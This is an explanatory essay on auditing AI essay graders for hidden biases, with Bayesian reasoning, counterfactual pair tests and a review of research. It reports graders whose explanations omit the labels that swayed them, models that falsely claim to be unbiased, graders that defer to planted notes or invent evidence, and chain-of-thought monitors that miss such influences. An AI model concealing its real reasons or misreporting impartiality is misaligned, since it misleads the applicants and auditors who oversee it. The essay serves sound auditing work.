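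Knowledge of the grader's training is one way to rank the candidates. Imagine two auditors who each test 1,000 random essays on different graders. Both would recognise a bonus for praising the company on sight, and neither sees one. The first has read the training records, found no link to the company and started with a 1% suspicion of a bonus that affects 1 essay in 1,000. The second knows that the company supplied the training essays and started at 20%. Bayes' rule gives

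first auditor: (0.01 × 0.37) / (0.01 × 0.37 + 0.99) ≈ 0.4%

second auditor: (0.20 × 0.37) / (0.20 × 0.37 + 0.80) ≈ 8%

The test results are identical, but the second auditor should remain about twenty times as suspicious as the first, because most of the first auditor's confidence came from the training records.

Preferring simple rules also leaves fewer possible explanations for a set of grades, but a simple rule can be unfair. "Longer essays get higher marks" is much simpler than any full account of good argument. If length and quality usually go together in the sample, both rules will fit fairly well, and a preference for simplicity will favour the biased one. It is also unclear why simplicity should count as evidence at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine, who did most to spread the idea of underdetermination, regarded simplicity as a pragmatic virtue.

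Bou and colleagues infer a model's reward by comparing its outputs from before and after training, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features that a fixed language model extracts from the text. They tested the method on models they had trained with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. When they then trained the original model on the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true one. But the method could not recover an objective that no weighted sum of those features can express, however many examples it had.

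This reply refutes the claim that all the rules that fit the grades are equally believable, but it relies on evidence from outside the grades, which the auditor must then defend. An applicant who has only a grade cannot use this reply.

### Limiting the harm without finding the cause

A foundation may not need to know why its grader behaves as it does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data, even when the data are infinite, but that this ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended use. An applicant who narrowly missed a scholarship is affected the same way whether a bonus serves the company's profits or its reputation. The foundation could instead ask how many of this year's decisions are wrong.

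Suppose experts check a random 3,000 of this year's decisions and find no errors. The foundation can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This guarantee is useful and doesn't depend on any theory of the grader's goals, but the experts must be able to tell wrong decisions from right ones, because the grades alone don't show which are wrong.

The company bonus could also stay well within that limit. It affects about 10 applicants in 10,000 and changes the decision only for those who would otherwise have scored between 55 and 60, so on average it alters fewer than two decisions. A small overall error rate is therefore evidence that most applicants were graded correctly, but only weak evidence against a hidden objective that affects so few of them.

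Measuring an average difference between groups is easier than finding an unknown rule. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. More queries and more computing improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal activity did. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for estimating such gaps in language models. The method, tested on detecting hate speech and inferring people's professions, needed about a tenth as many queries as ordinary sampling. The paper also warns that a model can satisfy the chosen measure of fairness and still cause serious harm that the measure misses.

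Queries can reveal unexpected flaws in some models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor with only query access found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, although most of the problems it listed were false leads. The underdetermination argument therefore does not imply that audits by query must fail.

An auditor can sometimes forecast the risk of behaviour too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, even when it had not yet produced one. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of queries. With 900 queries, they forecast the risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on misuse. The auditor has to name the behaviour in advance and assume that test queries and real ones come from the same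 source.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects exactly. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models of the illness fit everything the AI has done so far, but they predict different results for these new patients. In one model, the average benefit is 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. In the other, it is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the AI's past behaviour cannot show which treatment it will choose.

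Behaviour still rules out some possibilities. In this example, the second treatment's advantage in the AI's internal model must lie between −0.4 and +0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1. The range tends to be narrower when the new conditions were common in the earlier data. This is a reason to test the scholarship grader on essays from the towns and schools where the foundation will use it. A limit based on last year's national sample may not hold in the company town.

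### Human examiners have the same problem

Nobody can infer a human examiner's motives from a list of marks either. An examiner who gives high marks to essays about the company may own shares in it, admire it or like essays about business. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is itself about people. If underdetermination were enough reason to reject a grader, we would have to reject human examiners too.

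People can often infer what lies behind a human examiner's grades, partly because they know a good deal about one another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about animals, whose behaviour usually serves familiar drives such as feeding or fleeing. It is much less clear what drives language models have, if any. An auditor who assumes that an examiner wants to be paid, dislikes extra work and favours friends will often be right, but has no equally reliable list of motives for a language model. The auditor can also compare what an examiner says with what the examiner does outside the marking room, which is not possible with a grader that only returns numbers.

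A bias can also affect more applicants when one model does all the grading. If 50 examiners mark 200 essays each, one examiner's dislike of a dialect affects at most 200 applicants, and a comparison with the other 49 examiners may expose it. If one model with the same bias grades all 10,000 essays, it marks down every essay in that dialect, and there are no other graders to compare it with.

A language model is easier to investigate than a human examiner in one respect. A human examiner would recognize a resubmitted essay by the second or third copy, but an auditor can give a model a thousand slightly different versions, and it will have no memory of the earlier ones if each request starts afresh.

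## What a written explanation would add

The argument that grades alone cannot reveal their cause depends on the auditor having no trustworthy explanation of them. Suppose the scholarship grader had written "2 points off for dialect" beside the 59. The auditor could rewrite the essay in standard English, resubmit it and check whether the grade rises to 61. A few such tests would replace the thousands of random essays it can take to find an unknown rule, because the auditor would know which feature to change.

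A wrong comment is also somewhat useful. If the grader's comment attributes the mark to a weak conclusion, the auditor can strengthen the conclusion and resubmit the essay. If the mark stays at 59, the auditor has ruled out that explanation. But if the comments never mention dialect, the auditor could go on ruling out explanations for a long time. The grader might leave dialect out because it cannot describe what influenced the mark, or because it gives a more respectable reason instead.

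### Detecting a flaw and naming it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether language models can describe the flaws they detect. They trained each model to summarise one aspect of a passage, to say whether a summary contained a flaw, and to write a criticism of the summary. Anything the model used to detect a flaw should therefore also have been available when it wrote the criticism.

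To compare a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them, the researchers had it write two summaries of the same passage and tried different ways of picking the better one. In one method, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the summary with the lower estimate. In another, the model wrote a criticism of each summary, people judged how valid and serious the criticism was, and the researchers used those judgments to choose a summary. Each choice was compared with a random pick. Choosing at random wins 50% of the time, and choosing perfectly wins only 75%, because half the time the random pick is also the better summary. If choosing by the model's estimates gives better summaries than choosing by its criticisms, the model can detect more flaws than it can describe.

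The estimates picked better summaries than the criticisms did. The gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability, so there was no sign that more capable models would close it. The estimates also did better on a logic puzzle, but the criticisms did better on addition and a reading test. The gap on summaries appeared even though the method gives criticisms a slight advantage, since a model can offer a criticism it is unsure of and leave people to reject it if it is wrong.

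Saunders and colleagues suggest one way a model could detect a flaw without knowing what it is. The model might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to have more flaws. This would be a serious problem in a grader. If essays in a certain dialect scored lower in its training data, the grader could mark down the next one without finding any flaw it could name.

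Later work has found gaps in both directions. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses two stages of training to teach a model to criticise answers. The first stage teaches it to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, the model detected an error after the first stage but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was also wrong. After the second stage, its advice was good. A single example is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers have to train error detection and advice separately.

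The opposite happened with medical notes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one without. Models often reported an error in both. On one dataset, they pointed to the right sentence in the flawed note in an average of 70% of these failed pairs. In 38%, they pointed to the relevant sentence in both notes, although it was wrong in only one. A comment can therefore direct a reader to the right sentence even when the model fails to distinguish the correct version from the wrong one.

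A grader may also detect more than its verdict shows. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that graders' internal activity can indicate people's preferences more accurately than their verdicts do. An auditor who can only ask the grader questions would miss this information.

### Labels that change the verdict but not the explanation

A grader may also be influenced by something it could easily describe. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to texts and checked whether the grader's explanation mentioned them. They built on two earlier findings. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model steered towards a biased answer writes step-by-step reasoning that justifies the answer without mentioning what steered it. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and found that reasoning models often followed the hints but rarely mentioned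 doing so.

Marioriyad and colleagues used six models as graders. Each model chose the better text in 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason. The researchers added a made-up label for each text after the pair, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. They then swapped the labels and changed nothing else. Other labels described the source of the text or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

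They measured how far the swap moved the verdicts, and how many explanations mentioned the label. The same group's earlier experiment, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gives the raw figures behind one such shift. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when the label made it the newer one, and in 42% when the label made it the older one:

verdict shift = 72% − 42% = 30 percentage points

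None of its explanations mentioned the date. The 2026 paper reports the same two results for GPT-4o.

An honest grader would not have to mention the date every time, because in many pairs one answer is better regardless of the labels. But a 30-point shift means that at least 30 of the 100 choices changed when the labels did. In each of those pairs, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts, so an honest grader would have mentioned the date in at least 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15%.

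On the stories, explanations fell short of this minimum for every grader, for both date and education labels:

| Grader | Shift towards "new" (points) | Explanations mentioning date | Shift towards "educated" (points) | Explanations mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
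| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Qwen3-235B mentioned education most often, but with a shift of 74 points, at least 37% of explanations should mention it. Labels for the author's age also shifted verdicts on the stories, by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, but none of the six graders' explanations mentioned those labels.

Some graders mentioned the date more often when judging factual answers. Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. Across all the labels, verdicts shifted by an average of about 18 points on factual answers, where 10% of explanations mentioned the label, and 23 points on stories, where 2% did. The explanations therefore mentioned the label least often where quality is most a matter of taste, which is a bad sign for scholarship essays.

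Mentioning a trait doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict, either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any grader, and no explanation mentioned them. With 100 pairs per test, shifts of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The instructions in these experiments listed the verdict before the reason. A grader that followed that order chose before it began to explain, so the explanation could not have affected the choice.

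### Whether newer models are more open

All six graders are now out of date, but research has found the same problem in later models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When this sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the applicant's level of debt as an insurmountable concern in one and as acceptable in the other, though either explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

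Models can also conceal a bias like the scholarship grader's company bonus. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values, including a preference for the company that developed them, affect the information they give. When asked for rough numerical estimates, Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased, whereas Qwen models explained how their values had affected the answer. A grader's claim to be impartial is therefore weak evidence of impartiality.

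Some of the newest models resist some irrelevant information. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave seven models records of earlier cases to consult. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, shifted their decisions towards the recorded outcomes, but the paper detected no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models. It did not measure whether the models mentioned this influence.

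In other cases, anyone who reads the whole record can see the influence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied graders that can run code and inspect files to check whether another AI system has completed a task. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts. In between 67% and 75% of these reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grader investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Smaller models more often stopped checking early or invented evidence.

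An auditor who reads the Claude graders' full working would see the correct conclusion and the reversal, while someone who receives only the verdict would not. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to ignore earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%.

### Reasoning written before the verdict

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this text as it produces the verdict, so the working can influence the verdict, unlike a comment added afterwards. A second model, called a monitor, can check the working for signs of bias.

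Two results from 2025, both described in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), give grounds for optimism about what a written explanation would add. Guan and colleagues found that leading models' written reasoning was fairly informative across a wide range of tests, and more so when it was longer. Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to hide an influence from a monitor when they cannot reach the answer without writing out the steps.

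Models also acknowledge hints more often than the work on labels might suggest. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found that they acknowledged a hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had influenced them, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates depend on who judges the acknowledgements. One model's rate was 81.0% by the main method and 71.9% by another.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland had seven reasoning models rate essays, job applicants, medical patients and creative writing from 1 to 10. They added irrelevant details, such as a remark that the essay's writer was the grader's boss, and kept those that moved the average rating by at least half a point. A monitor then read the models' written reasoning and caught the influence in only 57% of cases, even though it knew which detail to look for.

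The researchers then told the grader to concentrate on the substance and set other details aside, as a careful organisation might. Some details still changed the ratings, and the monitor caught only 25% of these. The detection rate fell partly because the grader's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a detail and then dismissed it as irrelevant. A foundation that tells its grader to stick to the rubric may therefore make any remaining bias harder to detect.

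Bayes' rule, used earlier to calculate the suspicion left after a clean sample of essays, also applies when a monitor finds nothing in the working. Suppose the monitor never raises a false alarm and the auditor begins with a 20% suspicion that a particular detail affects the grades. The table shows how much suspicion should remain, given the detection rates Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured.

| Task | Caught, no instruction | Caught, with instruction | Remaining suspicion, no instruction | Remaining suspicion, with instruction |
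|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 83% | 69% | 4% | 7% |
| Creative writing | 54% | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Job applicants | 46% | 9% | 12% | 19% |
| Medical patients | 42% | 5% | 13% | 19% |

The model's written reasoning is worth reading for essays, since a clean report lowers the auditor's suspicion from 20% to 4% or 7%. For job applicants under the stricter instruction, a clean report hardly changes the auditor's suspicion. These rates come from tests in which someone added conspicuous details to the prompt. A monitor might find the influence of a dialect harder to spot because it runs through the whole essay.

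The monitor did better when the model had to reason its way to the detail's relevance. In a separate test with everyday choices such as booking a flight, the researchers replaced a plain remark about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. The detection rate rose from 12% to 51%, because the model had to write down the links to follow them. A grader can probably react to dialect without any written steps, so this result gives little reason to expect that an explanation would reveal the two-point deduction. An explanation seems more likely to reveal the company bonus, at least for essays that help the company only indirectly, because a grader might have to work out who the company's business partners are before it could favour them.

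Where information comes from also affects whether a model discloses using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences and asked for their view on a contested question. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state its decision to tailor the answer if the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than if it came from the user's message. The models also disclosed this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. A grader that looks up an applicant's file might similarly omit what it found there from its explanation.

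Asking for more reasoning can strengthen a bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five models compare two summaries written by the same language model, but labelled one as the work of an older type of system. The labels alone moved between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the verdict they suggested. Prompting for structured step-by-step reasoning increased this shift in every model, to as much as 71%.

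### Training graders to give better reasons

Developers can reward a grader for its reasons as well as its verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that multiplies a score for the correct verdict by a score for how well the grader's reasons match those that people gave, so a correct verdict with poor reasons gets a low score. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), Sun, Bai and colleagues instead check whether a justification is valid and supports the verdict. Their training improved graders' reasons and verdicts, and it made the graders less sensitive to the order of the two answers being compared.

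These methods reward sound reasons, but a sound reason may still be unfaithful. Suppose the people who marked the training essays took 2 points off for dialect but wrote comments about structure. A grader trained to match their marks and comments would learn to do the same. Its explanations would become more convincing but would still omit the actual cause of the lower mark.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a different kind of training, aimed at honesty. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them the model answered a factual question wrongly, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They next gave the model long tasks with a secret objective and told it not to reveal the objective. In one task, the model acted as a tutor while trying to get the student to receive a suspicious link. Afterwards they asked the model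 whether it had any hidden goals.

Without the training, which did not mention secret goals, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. With it, the model scored 0.98 on a measure that reaches 1 only if the model admits every hidden objective and never confesses to one it does not have. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

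The results also partly explain why the method worked. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model only to admit false answers that they had supplied. The honesty also mostly failed to carry over when the training called an answer false but the model was confident it was true. The method made the model less likely to follow the operator's instructions when a user contradicted them (61% of the time, down from 72%), and it did not stop the model from pursuing the secret objective.

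Whether questioning would expose the scholarship grader's hidden property depends largely on where that property came from. If someone at the foundation had written the company bonus into the grader's instructions, the case would be close to the experiment, and questioning a model with this training might well expose the bonus. If the dialect deduction came from patterns in the training essays, the model would have no instruction to repeat and might be unable to report that it makes the deduction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their secret objectives were all in the prompt and that a model can report only what it can put into words.

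### Explanations as grounds for an appeal

People misreport their reasons too. In an experiment that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None of them mentioned its position when asked why. If an explanation were useful only as a faithful account of the examiner's reasons, there would be little point in asking human examiners for one either.

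But an explanation also gives the applicant something to dispute. Suppose the comment beside the 59 says the conclusion does not answer the question. An appeal panel reads the conclusion, finds that it does, and regrades the essay at 61. The applicant gets the scholarship even though the comment was unfaithful and nobody mentioned dialect.

The appeal fails if the comment is true. The conclusion may be weak and the essay may still deserve 61 even counting that weakness, but the panel would check the comment, agree with it and leave the mark at 59. An unfaithful grader is therefore hardest to challenge when its criticisms are accurate, because the panel then has a good reason to stop looking.

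The law on explanations mostly concerns this second use. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. These systems include some used in education and recruitment. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An applicant would learn that a model had scored the essay and how much the score counted, but not necessarily which features of the essay affected the score.

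In England and Wales, a student's chance of successfully challenging a mark may depend on whether a person or a model decided it. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that the body which hears students' complaints cannot consider matters of academic judgement. The rule protects an expert's opinion of the work, so a student generally cannot argue that an essay deserved a higher mark. But the student can dispute whether an expert formed an opinion at all, because that is a question of fact. Wonkhe argues that universities could lose this protection if a model decides the mark and an academic merely signs it off. The article reports no ruling on such a case. In an earlier case, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the complaints body gave more weight to the marker's account than to a detection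 tool.

A human check helps only if the person is willing to disagree with the model. Wonkhe describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. When the mark was too low, the teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less, and their marks ended up 22% further from the right one. When it was too high, the source made no difference. A reviewer who sees the model's mark first would therefore do the most harm to applicants with unfairly low grades.

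Ofqual, England's exams regulator, recommends in a paper cited by Wonkhe that a person mark the work separately, so that they cannot anchor on the model's mark. A separate mark would also help the applicant whose grader gives accurate but irrelevant criticisms, since the panel would be judging the essay and not the comment. But having people mark every essay in full would remove the cost saving that made the grader attractive.

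## Testing a grader by changing one feature at a time

Even when a grader gives no reasons, an auditor can rewrite an essay in another dialect and compare the two marks. Two inputs that differ only in the feature under test are called a counterfactual pair. One pair proves little, because random error alone often produces a gap of two points, so the auditor averages the gap over many pairs to measure how much the feature changes the mark.

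Researchers first used this method on people. In the 1960s, sociolinguists had listeners rate recordings of a speaker saying the same phrase in different accents, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Economists later did something similar with job applications. In the best-known case, described in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. They reported in 2004 that CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

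### The procedure

For the scholarship grader, a full test of the dialect deduction has seven steps.

1. Choose one feature and decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Here the feature is the dialect and the effect is a deduction of 2 points.
2. Build the pairs. Take real essays in standard English and rewrite each one in the dialect, keeping its argument and examples.
3. Make a placebo version of each essay, with about as many changes but none that involve dialect, such as swapping one ordinary word for another.
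4. Submit every version as a separate request, in random order.
5. Grade each version several times if the grader's marks vary.
6. For each essay, subtract the placebo version's mark from the dialect version's mark. Average these differences and calculate a 95% confidence interval.
7. Repeat the test on new essays.

The placebo is needed because rewriting an essay also changes its length, rhythm and perhaps clarity, and a grader may react to any of these. If the dialect version scores 2 points below the original and the placebo version scores 0.5 below it, the dialect accounts for only 1.5 points of the drop. The original's mark cancels out of this calculation, so step 6 compares the two edited versions directly.

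Submitting the essays in random order helps keep a change partway through the test, such as a model update, from skewing the results. When a grader chooses between two texts, their order in the prompt also matters. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the better of two answers from first place to second. This overturned 52.8% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct choices and 9.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. An auditor who always put the dialect version second could mistake this effect for a bias against dialect.

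The confidence interval must be based on the number of essays, not the number of gradings. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) made eight versions of each of 801 applications for teaching jobs in Texas, or 6,408 in total. Eight versions of one application contain less information than eight different applications, so the researchers treated the versions of each application as one cluster when calculating the margins of error.

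The last step is to retest the chosen feature on new essays, which give a fairer estimate of its effect because they weren't used to choose it. An auditor who tests many features will get some false alarms, and even real effects look too large when the auditor reports only the significant ones. In a test of 71 pairs like the one worked out below, an average difference has to reach about 1.4 points to be significant, so a true deduction of 1 point would appear as 1.4 or more whenever the test detected it.

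Work on spoken accents shows the value of repeating a test with new recordings. It is hard to change a speaker's accent and nothing else, so accent tests usually compare different people, whose voices and recordings also differ. *VIBE* (2026) tests language models that take speech as input. In its first set of recordings, every speaker read the same paragraph. In the repeat, 24 speakers from different language backgrounds read a larger and more varied set of sentences. The two tests ranked the models similarly by accent bias, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In both, accent made the most difference when the models gave advice and the least when they reviewed job candidates. The average scores for these tasks in the repeat were 8.25 and 1.97 on the paper's measure of bias. Reviewing candidates is the closest of the tasks to grading, so a large accent effect in a model's advice does not imply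 an equally large one in its marks.

### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point deduction if it exists (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. The number of pairs required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the deduction and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. If s is 6 points, then

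n = 7.85 × 36 / 4 ≈ 71 pairs

Without pairs, the auditor would have to compare essays by different applicants, some in the dialect and some in standard English. Those marks have a standard deviation of 12, and both groups contribute to the uncertainty:

n = 2 × 7.85 × 144 / 4 ≈ 565 essays in each group

The paired test therefore takes 142 gradings, and the unpaired one takes 1,130. Pairing helps because both versions of an essay make the same argument, so the effect of the argument's strength on the grade cancels out.

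An auditor who sees only whether each essay passed needs more pairs, because both essays in most pairs will get the same result. The table assumes that the standard English versions average 60, which is also the pass mark.

| Deduction or bonus | Pairs, with marks | Pairs, with only pass or fail | Unpaired essays in each group, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 283 | about 1,160 | about 2,260 |
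| 2 points | about 71 | about 300 | about 565 |
| 5 points | about 12 | about 60 | about 90 |

The last row applies to the bonus for praising the company. An auditor who suspects this bonus can test for it with about a dozen essays that praise the company, each paired with a version that names a rival instead. A random sample would need about 45,000 essays.

The value of 6 points for s combines two sources of variation. If the random error in one mark has a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two marks has a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 points. The deduction might also be larger for some essays than for others. If its standard deviation is 2 points, s is √(32 + 4) = 6 points.

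Repeated grading reduces only the part of s due to random error. If the auditor grades each version four times, s falls to √(8 + 4), or about 3.5, and the test needs only 24 essays but takes 192 gradings instead of 142. Repetition is a good choice when suitable essays are scarce or hard to rewrite. Otherwise, the auditor learns more from grading a new essay than from regrading an old one.

Unpaired comparisons, even large ones, can't separate a grader's bias from real differences between applicants. Gaebler and colleagues first compared the ratings that GPT-3.5 gave the real applicants on a scale from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than White applicants did, but White applicants more often received at least a 4. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could have reflected differences in qualifications. Ruling that out required the paired test, in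 which each application appeared under names of different races and genders. The eight models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. A later version of the work covered 11 models and found the same pattern, though the differences were often just a few percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

### Edits that also change the quality

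Writing style is the nearest thing in recent experiments to the scholarship grader's dialect deduction. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of a non-native speaker. Two models then marked all the versions from 1 to 10, under instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. On the essays, both models did so anyway:

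| Change to the essay | Points lost, LLaMA 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each figure is an average over only 20 pairs, but the largest, 1.90 points, has a margin of error of about 0.2 because the model reacted so consistently. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 results was significant, and one false positive in 12 tests would be unsurprising.

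One possible objection is that the informal essays really were worse. Slang can blur a distinction that the original made clearly, and the researchers wrote both the answers and the edits. The mathematics results weaken this objection but do not rule it out. A model can check whether x equals 4 however casually the student writes it, but the strength of an argument depends partly on its wording. The grader might have followed its instructions and still rated the informal argument as less convincing.

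The auditor can ask people who speak the dialect whether the two versions make the same argument equally well, without telling them what the test is for. Editing in both directions also helps. Suppose the grader deducts 2 points for the dialect, and rewriting an essay in either direction lowers its score by 1 point. Essays rewritten from standard English into the dialect will lose 3 points, while essays rewritten from the dialect into standard English will gain only 1. The average of the two gaps is 2 points, which is the true deduction for the dialect. If the auditor had tested only the first group, the estimate would have been 3 points.

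Dialect research has to separate the effects of race and prestige, as well as style and quality. Earlier studies compared African American Vernacular English with Standard American English, so a difference in judgements could reflect the speaker's assumed race or the dialect's lower prestige. In a prize-winning paper at a 2026 AI ethics conference, Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. These varieties differ in prestige but come from the same country, so comparing them should help to isolate the effect of prestige. According to Dalhousie News, the researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They had ten models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how much the judgements drew on traits such as "trustworthy" or "shady".

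The experiment produced more than half a million scored observations and found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the four versions mean the same thing. That follows only if the translations also match in tone and formality, and a large sample doesn't correct for a poor translation. The models were also judging people's character, not essay quality. The finding makes it more plausible that a grader would deduct points for dialect, but an auditor still has to measure the size of the deduction in a particular grader.

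Zhou and colleagues tried to remove bad edits automatically. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, tests graders for twelve biases, including preferences for long answers, confident wording, attractive formatting and answers a majority supposedly favours. They started with pairs of answers people had already ranked. For most of the biases, they had a language model rewrite the worse answer to add the tempting feature and rewrite the better one to reduce it. For race and gender, they added a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the edited pairs, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which this model still preferred the answer people had preferred.

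The filter removed between 21% and 42% of the pairs for each of the nine biases it was applied to. Gemini may have rejected a pair because the edit changed the quality, because Gemini shared the bias, or because it disagreed with the human ranking even before the edit. The filter therefore tends to keep pairs where the bias doesn't change Gemini's judgment, so graders with similar weaknesses may look better on the benchmark than they are.

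The benchmark's main measure is the share of a grader's correct choices that become wrong after the edit. The benchmark has no placebo edit, but the wrong choices that become correct can partly serve as a control. If an edit only added noise, about as many choices should change from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong.

| Grader | Correct choices overturned | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
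|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | 20.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, nearly all the changes were in the direction expected from bias. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the changes were split much more evenly between the two directions, so most of its 10.2% could be instability. The net loss for the Skywork reward model was not statistically significant. These totals can also hide a strong bias among several weak ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 22.1% of its correct choices to attractive formatting but only 3.1% to added citations and appeals to authority.

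### Labels that leave the text unchanged

If the feature is a fact about the writer, an auditor can change only the label and keep the essay word for word the same, so its quality stays constant. The experiments described earlier, on false dates and "your own selection" labels, worked this way.

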